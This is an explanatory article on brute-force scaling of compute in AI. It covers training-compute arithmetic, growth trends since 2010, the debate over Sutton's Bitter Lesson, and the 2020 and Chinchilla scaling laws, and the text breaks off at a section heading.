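# Brute-force scaling of compute as a strategy for AI progress

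## What does it mean to scale AI by brute force?

Brute-force scaling is the strategy of trying to improve artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by using more hardware, larger models and more data, while leaving a method that already works largely unchanged. The term is used more loosely here than in older computer science, where "brute force" meant trying every possibility in turn. The strategy increases compute, AI researchers' word for the computation used to train or run a model and, loosely, for the chips that supply it. The compute behind leading models has grown roughly fourfold a year since about 2010. AI has improved enormously over the same period, and people disagree about how much of the improvement the extra compute explains.

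Scaling AI by brute force means increasing data and compute while mostly leaving the algorithms unchanged. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes these as three technical inputs to AI, alongside the skilled people who combine them. Algorithms specify the operations to perform on the data, and hardware carries them out.

### How training uses compute

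Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks, which perform a very long series of simple arithmetic steps. A network takes in numbers that represent words or pixels. Each layer multiplies its inputs by other numbers, adds up the results and passes the sums to the next layer, until the last layer produces an answer. The multipliers are the model's parameters, or weights. Before training, they are more or less random, so the answers are meaningless.

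To train a language model, a program feeds the network a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program compares those probabilities with the token that came next and computes the loss, a number that is high when the prediction was bad. It then works backward through the layers to calculate, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with more text until the network has processed billions or trillions of tokens.

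Researchers count this work in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition, multiplication or similar step on real numbers as computers store them. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip.) For an ordinary language model a rule of thumb gives the total:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute can be estimated with the formula C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working backward takes about four more operations. The formula is a back-of-the-envelope form, as Lu (2026) says in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, but it works well. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about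 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and the research nonprofit Epoch AI lists 3.1 × 10²³. A chip that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need about 25 years to train the model, and a thousand such chips would need about nine days.

Under this formula, doubling the parameters doubles the compute, and so does doubling the text. Developers usually increase both, because a large network trained on little text wastes much of its capacity. A model twice as large therefore tends to need about four times as much compute to train. The best split between size and text comes from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict the loss. Text that passes through the network twice counts twice in D. In networks that switch on only some of their parameters for each token, N includes only the active ones.

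### Where the compute goes

Everything so far describes pretraining, the first and most general stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the many other techniques in modern AI as mostly ways to harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

Reinforcement learning is the second stage of training. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass a set of tests, and receives a reward if it succeeds. Training then makes outputs like the rewarded ones more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Much of the compute in this stage goes into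 generating the attempts, many of which fail.

Test-time compute is the computing power used to run a model after training. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or try a problem many times, and each extra token requires more arithmetic. A single answer uses little compute compared with training. At roughly two FLOP per parameter per token, a thousand-token answer from GPT-3 took about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, around a billionth of the training run. But training happens once, and the compute used for answers adds up for as long as people use the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, took the early results of OpenAI's o3 model as a sign that more computing power per problem could overcome earlier limits, while making models more expensive to use.

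One consequence is that training no longer gives a model a single, fixed level of ability. Most tests of AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps, cap the compute an agent may use. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising these caps changed the agents' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the best models seemed to be improving.

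Pretraining's share of training compute has fallen. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI, and a pretraining figure was a fair proxy for a model's capability. Developers now also put substantial compute into reinforcement learning for reasoning, generating artificial training text, and distillation (training one model on another's output). Official counting methods often leave out this compute, so two published figures for "training compute" may not cover the same things.

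### More hardware, better hardware, better algorithms

A company that wants a stronger model can buy more chips or run its existing ones for longer. It can also buy better chips, which do more operations per second or per unit of electricity, or change the method so that training needs fewer operations. Strictly speaking, brute force means adding chips or running them longer. Better chips are an engineering achievement, but they appear in the statistics as more compute because they also raise the FLOP total.

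Lu separates the computation a model requires from the physical resources needed to supply it. The energy a training run uses is its total FLOP divided by the FLOP the whole system delivers per joule, so a system that is twice as efficient can do the same run with half the electricity. A FLOP count alone is therefore a poor guide to how much money, power or time a run took. Two runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, one in 2023 and one in 2026, involve the same amount of arithmetic but could cost very different amounts.

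Better algorithms work on the other side of that division, by lowering the FLOP total that a given result requires. They raise capability without raising the investment, as Sastry and colleagues put it, and their example is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose inventors used about as much data and compute as people already had. Algorithmic efficiency is the measure of such gains: how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Effective compute combines it with hardware, by multiplying the physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. With invented numbers:

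- A 2024 method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score and a 2026 method needs 10²³, so algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold.
- A 2026 training run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method therefore amounts to 10 × 10²⁵ = 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, in 2024 terms.

Effective compute is the compute that an older method would have needed to get the same result. It is usually extrapolated from smaller runs, because hardly anyone pays for a very large run with an outdated method just to check.

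The line between hardware and method is also less clear than the definitions suggest, because some of what looks like brute force is skilled engineering. Chips in a large cluster never reach their rated speed, since they spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard just to keep utilization, the share of rated speed achieved, from falling as chips get faster and clusters get larger. An outside observer who sees a bigger model trained at the same utilization as last year records a lot of compute growth and no algorithmic progress, despite all the invention involved. Epoch AI found that utilization rose about 1.1-fold a year, though from only 22 models.

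### Growth since 2010

Our World in Data, a research publisher that charts long-run trends, drew on Epoch AI's database in December 2026 and put the growth in training compute for notable models at roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. "Notable" covers 1,102 models that, for example, set a new record or came into wide use. Growth of 4.3-fold a year means a doubling in a little under six months and a factor of about two million in a decade. The highest estimate belongs to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Earlier landmarks from the same database show the distance covered:

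| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image recognition) | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 660,000 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 45 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 billion |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 2 billion |

The estimated growth rate depends on which models are included. Epoch AI found about fourfold growth a year for 2010 to 2022, and four- to fivefold in an update two years later. Its regression on 428 models gave 4.7-fold, with a 90% confidence interval from 4.3 to 5.2. The data probably don't justify an estimate more precise than "between four and five". In the last step in the table, the record not quite doubled in fourteen months, whereas growth of 4.3-fold a year would have multiplied it by more than five. Two models are weak evidence of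 a slowdown, particularly when so many figures are missing.

Most of the growth in training compute has been brute force in the strict sense. For frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips per training run rose 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of the chips 1.41-fold. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 3.6-fold a year, rather than the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measures directly, because the database lacks some figures for some models. On a logarithmic scale, more chips and longer runs account for nearly three quarters of the 3.6-fold growth. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* likewise attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware.

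As an example of the current scale of training, OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra on over 100,000 graphics processors at a data center in Texas, its largest training project so far, according to an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement also credits years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so the model is not a clean test of hardware alone.

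These trends cover only models whose training compute is known or has been estimated. Our World in Data notes that about half of notable models have no such figure, including many of the newest leading models, because laboratories keep their training compute secret from competitors. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind its Claude models, and that most of those released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That is less than a ninth of the estimate for Astra. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that a LessWrong user, backslashN (2026), relayed in *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" does not rule out the largest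 Claude models having used more. Epoch AI assumes that its own estimates err neither high nor low on average, but by McCandlish's account, outside estimates for Claude were generally too high.

### Two claims

Arguments about scaling tend to run together two claims that need different evidence.

One claim behind brute-force scaling is that more hardware can substitute for better algorithms. If you keep the same method and add enough compute, the model will do what a better method would have done with less. The definition of effective compute partly assumes this, because it multiplies physical compute by algorithmic efficiency and so treats ten times the chips and a tenfold better method as interchangeable. Whether they are is an empirical question, and for some tasks there may be no affordable amount of compute that would let an old method match a better one.

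The other is that growth in inputs amounts to progress, either because having more chips, power or spending is itself progress or because it reliably leads to progress. Someone who holds this view can treat the two-billion-fold increase in the table above as a measure of AI progress without looking at what any of the models could do.

Someone can accept that hardware can substitute for better methods without accepting that more compute brings progress. If a company matches a rival's better algorithm by building a cluster ten times the size, hardware has substituted for method, but the company has only reached the same result at a much higher price. Someone can also hold the reverse. Researchers need chips to test new ideas, so growth in compute might reliably bring progress through better algorithms, even if hardware could never replace them. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting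 protein shapes, took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train in 2020, a hundredth of what GPT-3 took that year. Ranking the two by compute would make AlphaFold 2 the less important advance, but its low compute use doesn't show that extra hardware couldn't have made up for a worse design.

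## Where did the belief in scale come from, and what does it claim?

The best-known case for relying on scale is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the essay perhaps the most influential in the history of AI. Patel told Sutton that people use it to justify scaling up large language models (LLMs), but Sutton's claim is narrower than that use suggests.

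### Sutton's argument

The argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. A researcher whose project lasts a few years works as if the amount of compute were fixed. With fixed compute, one of the few ways to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. But over a slightly longer period, far more compute becomes available, and a method that can use it overtakes one that can't.

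Sutton grants that human knowledge and computation don't have to conflict, but he says they tend to in practice. Work on one takes time from the other, researchers grow attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale up.

The evidence comes from four episodes in the history of the field. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly through search, following an enormous number of possible moves and replies many steps ahead. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture how people understand a position, and they took the result badly. They said "brute force" might have won this time, but it was no general strategy and people didn't play that way. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. Researchers had put great effort into avoiding search, but the programs that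 finally won used it heavily, together with learning. By playing against itself, a program learned a value function, which estimates how promising each position is.

The other two episodes are about perception. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Entries that built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) later relied even less on built-in knowledge and used even more computation. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes, or used hand-designed descriptions of distinctive points in an image. Neural networks that learn from the images themselves replaced all of these methods.

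Sutton sees the same sequence in every case. Researchers build in what they know, which is satisfying and helps at first. Then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search or learning instead. He advises giving machines methods for discovering things and leaving out what people have already discovered, even simple ideas about space, objects and symmetry, because the world is too complex for anyone to write down.

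The argument is about how fast different methods improve as compute grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that with today's compute a program full of expert knowledge scores 60 on some test and a learning program scores 40. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 point to the expert program's score and 10 points to the learning program's. The learning program catches up once compute has grown about 170-fold, which takes 15 years if affordable compute doubles every two years, or three and a half years at the 4.3-fold annual growth of recent training runs. With a thousand times the original compute, the learning program scores 70, which the expert program would need ten billion times the original compute to reach.

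In this example, extra hardware changes which algorithm is better, but it doesn't make the choice of algorithm matter less. Search and learning are algorithms, and Sutton recommends them because they keep improving as compute grows. The claim that hardware can replace algorithms is stronger, and Sutton's argument counts against it, because it implies that some methods will waste any hardware they get. Sutton made the need for good algorithms explicit in 2026, in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*: "you want fancy algorithms that will scale with computation".

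Sutton is partly to blame for the stronger reading, because his essay also says that using computation is "the only thing that matters in the long run". *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a thesis on efficient network designs, describes how the belief "Scale Is All You Need" spread after the essay, and leaves open whether Sutton or his readers got it wrong. People also often confuse general methods with general-purpose systems. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the lesson but points out that a system for predicting protein shapes still benefits from working only on proteins, even if its designers need to know less and less about proteins.

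### From AlexNet to GPT-3

When Sutton wrote, researchers had recently seen neural networks succeed through scale. For decades, most of the field had thought them less promising than programs that apply logical rules to recorded knowledge, and early networks often worked worse than the alternatives. Geoffrey Hinton, one of their main defenders, at first thought the algorithms weren't quite right. "It turned out it was mainly a question of scale", he said in a 2019 interview quoted by the sociologist MacKenzie (2026) in *AI's Scale*.

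Data and hardware both changed around 2010. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues at Stanford recruited some 49,000 online workers to label the millions of pictures in ImageNet. Researchers also began using graphics chips, which manufacturers had designed for video games and which do many multiplications at once, as neural networks require. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) compares two projects. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. The second team needed fewer chips because its hardware suited the method better, a dependence that later writers call a "hardware lottery".

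In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network called AlexNet in the annual ImageNet competition. It ran on two Nvidia graphics chips in Krizhevsky's bedroom, and its error rate was 40% lower than the best conventional rival's. Many researchers took the result to mean that neural networks work once they have enough compute.

AlexNet is weaker evidence for scale than it may seem. It combined more compute with a very large hand-labeled dataset and a network design that its makers had adapted to images, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), by the statistician David Donoho, argues that other designs could have produced the same improvement with far less computation. On this view, the field followed AlexNet because it happened to win, and the billions of dollars spent afterward would have improved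 a different winner too. Nobody can test this, but it is plausible because researchers tend to improve whatever they spend the most money on.

OpenAI, which Altman, Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded in 2015, made scale a company strategy. According to MacKenzie, Altman later recalled that the founders believed deep learning worked and got better with scale, and that it took a "religious" level of belief to expect this to continue. The company then tested the belief on its GPT language models, keeping the basic Transformer design but enlarging it from 117 million parameters in 2018 to 1.5 billion in 2019 and 175 billion in 2020. In January 2020 an OpenAI team published scaling laws showing that the models' predictions of text improved smoothly with size, data and compute. GPT-3 followed in May. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, but it could translate, answer questions and do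 simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in the prompt.

Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, sees this as the moment when everyone realized they should scale. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he gave some of the credit to the word "scaling" itself, because people who heard it knew what to do. Companies liked scaling because more data and compute reliably produced a better model, whereas research might produce nothing.

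The GPT models also changed the kind of evidence available. Sutton had compared different methods over decades to see which won. OpenAI measured how much a single method improved with more compute. These measurements are more precise than Sutton's history, but they can't rule out a better method.

### Altman's logarithm

Altman turned the belief into an economic argument in *Three Observations*, a blog post from February 2025. Its first observation is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. Each equal gain in intelligence therefore requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. If going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP raises intelligence by one step, the next step takes 10²⁶ FLOP, so at constant prices each step costs ten times as much as the last. Machine translation researchers already knew this pattern. *First Tragedy, then Parse*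 (2023) reports that in every era of their field, each equal gain in translation quality required doubling the training text.

The logarithm alone is a reason to stop spending at some point, and MacKenzie thinks this "little word" should give readers pause. But Altman adds that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, which leads to much more use, and that the value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially as intelligence increases. He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

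A little algebra shows how much depends on the claim about value. Write R for resources, and let intelligence be k·ln R, as Altman proposes. If value V grew exponentially with intelligence, at some rate a, then

V = e^(a·k·ln R) = R^(ak)

Value would then be proportional to resources, R, raised to the power ak, and it would keep pace with spending only if ak were at least 1. If value grows faster than exponentially with intelligence, that exponent rises with R, and eventually each extra dollar returns more than the one before. If this is true, diminishing returns in intelligence don't matter much to an investor. But Altman offers no measurement of this growth, and he runs a company that has to raise enormous sums for chips. Intelligence also has no agreed unit, and the scaling laws Altman cites predict loss rather than intelligence.

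### Brooks, Donoho and the choice of cases

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. His main objection is that AI still relies on human ingenuity, but in different places. People designed the networks that won in vision to use convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole picture, so the network doesn't have to learn separately that a cat on the left is also a cat on the right. People also choose the architecture for each problem, label the training images and design specialized chips. Brooks calls leaving out this work sleight of hand, and proposes judging a method by all the resources it uses, including human effort and energy.

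Sutton's essay does mention convolution as one of the few notions that modern vision networks still use. A defender could add that moving the work may greatly reduce it, because convolution helps with almost any kind of picture, while a rule about pawn structure helps only in chess. One reader who commented on Brooks's post thought both men were right and suggested building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out correct ones.

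Recent results fit this compromise fairly well. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on two language models. The smaller one, with 104 billion parameters, needed a hand-designed reward before it would lay out its reasoning clearly and check its own answers. The larger one, with a trillion parameters, learned to do both without that reward. Sutton would predict this, though it is only one comparison between two models. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reports a study by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh of neural networks that predict the forces between atoms. Some of the networks had the symmetries of physics built in, so if the molecule turns, the predicted forces turn with it. These networks kept their advantage over the others as the models grew. This is a counterexample, because symmetry is on Sutton's list of things to leave out. It may be a special case, since physicists know these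 symmetries exactly, whereas a chess player's ideas about a position are approximate.

Donoho objects that the essay encouraged "brutal scaling", the habit of simply throwing more and better computing resources at a problem, and calls the rate at which this turns resources into performance "breathtakingly bad". On classification tasks, the gains are logarithmic or very nearly so. Donoho argues that society couldn't afford this approach if it were the only path to better models.

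Donoho also thinks Sutton leaves out the contribution of ideas. The Fast Fourier Transform, a method from the 1960s for breaking a signal into its frequencies, cut the work for n data points from roughly n² steps to n log n. For a million points, that is a factor of about 50,000. Hardware that doubled in speed every two years would take about 31 years to match it. Digital communications and smartphones relied on this method and a few others like it, and sales of those products paid for the next generation of chips. Donoho concludes that Moore's law would not have lasted 40 years without clever algorithms.

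This is a strong argument against anyone who thinks that progress comes entirely from hardware. It is weaker against Sutton, who never claimed that and could welcome the Fourier method as a general way to get more out of computation. Sutton's essay is easier to challenge where it assumes that computation will keep getting cheaper, because Donoho sees no concrete path to the next such miracle.

Donoho also predicted in 2023 that brute force was unlikely to produce as much progress over the next decade as it had before, because training costs couldn't rise another hundredfold or thousandfold. By late 2026 the largest known training run had used about 45 times as much compute as GPT-4, released in March 2023. Costs rose by less because chips improved, so the ceiling Donoho predicted remains untested. Models have improved enormously in the meantime, through better methods as well as more compute.

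Another worry is that Sutton picked cases that fit his argument. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes that Sutton's cases come from closed-ended domains such as games, object classification and speech recognition, where the task is fixed and success is easy to define, whereas common sense is open-ended. To show the difference, Marcus gave everyday puzzles to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. When the prompt described clothes left at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected, GPT-2 answered that they were "at my mom's house". When two of six frogs left a log and three joined, it gave the total as seventeen. Marcus predicted that systems without detailed internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2".

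Later language models answered such questions correctly, mostly because developers used larger networks, more data and more training, without building in the structured knowledge that Marcus wanted. That counts heavily against the prediction and adds open-ended language to the cases that fit. It doesn't fully answer the worry about selection, because people remember the general methods that succeeded, and nobody keeps a list of the ones that used a lot of compute and failed. The successes weren't purely due to compute, either. Deep Blue's makers, with help from grandmasters, had tuned by hand how it judged positions. *The Illusion of Replacement* criticizes both sides for arguing mostly by assertion and isolated demonstration. A fairer test would choose the problems before anyone knew the outcome, then plot how methods with and without built-in knowledge improve as compute grows. The study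 of atomic forces did roughly this for one domain and found that methods with built-in knowledge did better.

### Sutton and Sutskever change the subject

By 2025 two of the people most closely associated with scaling were saying things its supporters didn't expect. Sutton told Patel in September that LLMs might not be an instance of the bitter lesson. He said they use massive computation, at least up to the limits of the internet, but also build in a great deal of human knowledge because they learn from what people have written. He expects them to fall behind systems that learn continually from their own experience, by trying things, seeing what happens and adjusting.

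Patel replied that an LLM could be the starting point and that reinforcement learning could supply the experience afterward. Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge is always possible in principle, but in practice it has always turned out badly because people get locked into it. This is another historical generalization, and its choice of cases is open to the same objection. Sutton's answer also makes the lesson less useful as a guide, because LLMs will count as a scalable method if they keep succeeding and as human knowledge if they fail. On the Sequoia podcast in 2026, Sutton called LLMs both a positive and a negative example.

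In the same conversation, Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake". Laboratories generate it to get around the shortage of human text. Khurram Javed, with whom Sutton founded the company Oak Lab, explained that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good, so human expertise remains the bottleneck. Brooks had made much the same point about training sets in 2019. He concluded that human ingenuity, which every AI solution so far had required, should be counted among the resources a method uses, while Sutton and Javed want to remove people from the process.

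Events in 2026 count against Sutton's view of LLMs. AI systems built on them proved open problems in mathematics, and *Ring-Zero* got good results from the combination that Patel had defended. But Sutton had already argued that mathematics is different because its rules are known in advance and a machine can plan with them, whereas it has to learn how the physical world behaves. Most models also still don't learn while people use them. The exceptions Javed gave were models from the coding company Cursor, which updates them with batches of data from many users.

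In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. Now, Sutskever said, it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Sutskever argued that text for pretraining is finite, and that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but not transform everything. Important ideas also needed surprisingly little hardware. AlexNet used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64.

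Patel objected that the Transformer became dominant only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Patel asked how a company with 50 ideas and fewer chips than its rivals would know which one to back. Sutskever thought that showing a really different idea works doesn't require the largest possible experiment, though he accepted that more compute helps to build the very best system. He has a stake in this because he heads Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion, far less than the largest laboratories.

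So far, events in 2026 support about half of what Sutskever said. Anthropic advanced the frontier with some models that took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which suggests that research matters a great deal. But OpenAI also ran its largest training project yet, and the loss of the best models kept falling.

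## How much improvement does extra compute buy?

Researchers have measured the effect of extra compute most precisely on loss. Loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to each correct token in text it wasn't trained on. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". If the model, given the first three words, assigns "chocolate" a probability of 10%, the loss on that token is 2.3. At 50% the loss would be 0.69, and at 100% it would be zero.

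Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so loss is also called log-perplexity. A loss of 3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, which means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

### The power law of 2020

The scaling laws that OpenAI published before GPT-3 came from a large set of small experiments. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same fraction. For compute, divided in the best way between model size and training, they found

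L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is an 11% cut. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%, so a hundredfold increase cuts the loss by 21% in total. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or roughly a million, times the compute. At the 4.3-fold annual growth in compute for recent training runs, that would take nine and a half years.

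Model size and training data each have their own power law. With plenty of text, doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. With a large enough model, doubling the text cuts it by about 6%. If only one grows, the other becomes a bottleneck and the returns shrink. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth fortyfold had only a slight effect on the loss. This encouraged people to think that scale was what mattered, although a different kind of network could still follow a different curve.

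The trend held over more than seven orders of magnitude, with no sign of bending at the upper end. According to the paper, it has to flatten out before the loss reaches zero.

### Chinchilla and the balance of size and data

The 2020 paper also recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, and for the next two years they trained most of the largest models on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of model size. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

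At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the advice with more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. People finish the sentence "I really like" in many ways, so even a perfect model can't always predict the next word. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens, and it shrinks with more text. The researchers estimate A, B, α, β and E from their training runs.

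Because compute is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget who doubles the model has to halve the text. That lowers the size penalty and raises the data penalty. The best model is the one for which a slightly larger N would lower A/N^α by exactly as much as the lost text would raise B/D^β. Solving for that point gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so with ten times the compute, the model should be 3.2 times larger and trained on 3.2 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for model size in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with the 2020 estimate of 0.73.

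Much of the disagreement came from the training schedule used in the 2020 experiments. During training, developers gradually shrink the adjustments to the parameters, on a schedule that should end when the text does. The 2020 experiments used one long schedule for every model and measured the loss partway through, when the adjustments were still large. This made short training runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length, which distorted the comparison between adding text and adding parameters. Most of the 2020 runs also used much smaller models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best split shifts slightly with scale.

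To test the new formula, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as the company's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests and took much less compute to run. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, it averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. For two years, then, the leading laboratories had been building models that were too large for the amount of data they were trained on, and had wasted part of the money they spent on them.

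The usual rule of thumb from this work is 20 training tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, this minimizes the loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects to answer billions of questions may prefer to train a smaller model on far more text, because each answer then costs less. Many developers now deliberately use well over 20 tokens per parameter.

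### What the floor changes

If a developer always picks the best split, both penalties shrink at the same rate, and the formula reduces to

L = E + K/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α+β)

K is another constant. If α and β are both 0.3, for example, γ is 0.15. The table uses invented numbers to compare a law of this kind, with a floor of 2, with the 2020 law, which has no floor.

| Compute | Loss with no floor, exponent 0.05 | Loss with a floor of 2, exponent 0.15 |
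|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.71 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 2.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 2.13 |

After one tenfold increase in compute, the two laws differ by only 0.04, so either could easily fit experiments over a narrow range. The gap widens with more compute. Without a floor, every tenfold increase cuts the loss by 11%. With a floor of 2, successive tenfold increases cut it by 10%, 8% and 6%, and no amount of compute will halve a loss of 3.

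But only the part of the loss above the floor of 2 can be avoided, and halving that part, from 1.0 to 0.5, takes a hundred times the compute rather than a million times. Extra compute therefore looks much more effective when loss is measured from the floor than when it is measured from zero. Nobody observes the floor directly, however. Researchers extrapolate it from models that are still above it, and it differs from one kind of text to another.

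### Ord's paradox

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, asks why anyone was impressed by these laws. In computer science, a method that needs exponentially more resources for each equal step forward usually counts as a failure. Brute force in the older sense typically scales this way. For example, each extra digit on a combination lock multiplies the work by ten. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Both improvements were easy to see, but in most areas of life people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources.

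Ord restates the 2020 law by defining accuracy as one divided by the loss. Compute then has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, data as the 11th power and parameters as the 13th. This is polynomial growth, which computer scientists regard as better than exponential, but the polynomials they consider practical rarely have powers above 3. Chinchilla's curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so improving accuracy takes even more compute than a power law implies. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed at every level of accuracy but, on Ord's account, don't change the shape of the curve.

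The 20th power depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. A million-fold increase in compute that cuts loss from 6 to 3 doubles accuracy as Ord measures it, but it also cuts perplexity from about 400 to 20, which sounds much better. Ord's main point holds in either unit, though. Under the 2020 law, starting from a loss of 3, ten times the compute lowers perplexity only from 20 to 14.5, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by less.

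Ord accepts that scaling may have been a reasonable choice for the companies. When the scaling laws came out, the largest experiments were so cheap that a big company could afford to make them thousands of times larger, and the possible benefits, up to replacing much of human labor, might justify the cost. The laws are evidence that scaling brings poor but predictable returns. Ord also points out that people learn to think without reading the whole internet, so a much more efficient way of learning must be possible.

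It is hard to know whether a new design would change the exponents, because until recently no theory could predict them. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts them for models limited by data, using two properties of the text: how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more of the preceding text. The predictions closely matched the curves of small networks of two standard designs. If the exponent comes from the language, swapping one ordinary Transformer for another won't change it much. Ord's hope would then depend on a very different kind of learner, or on one that learns from something other than text.

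### What a small fall in loss is worth

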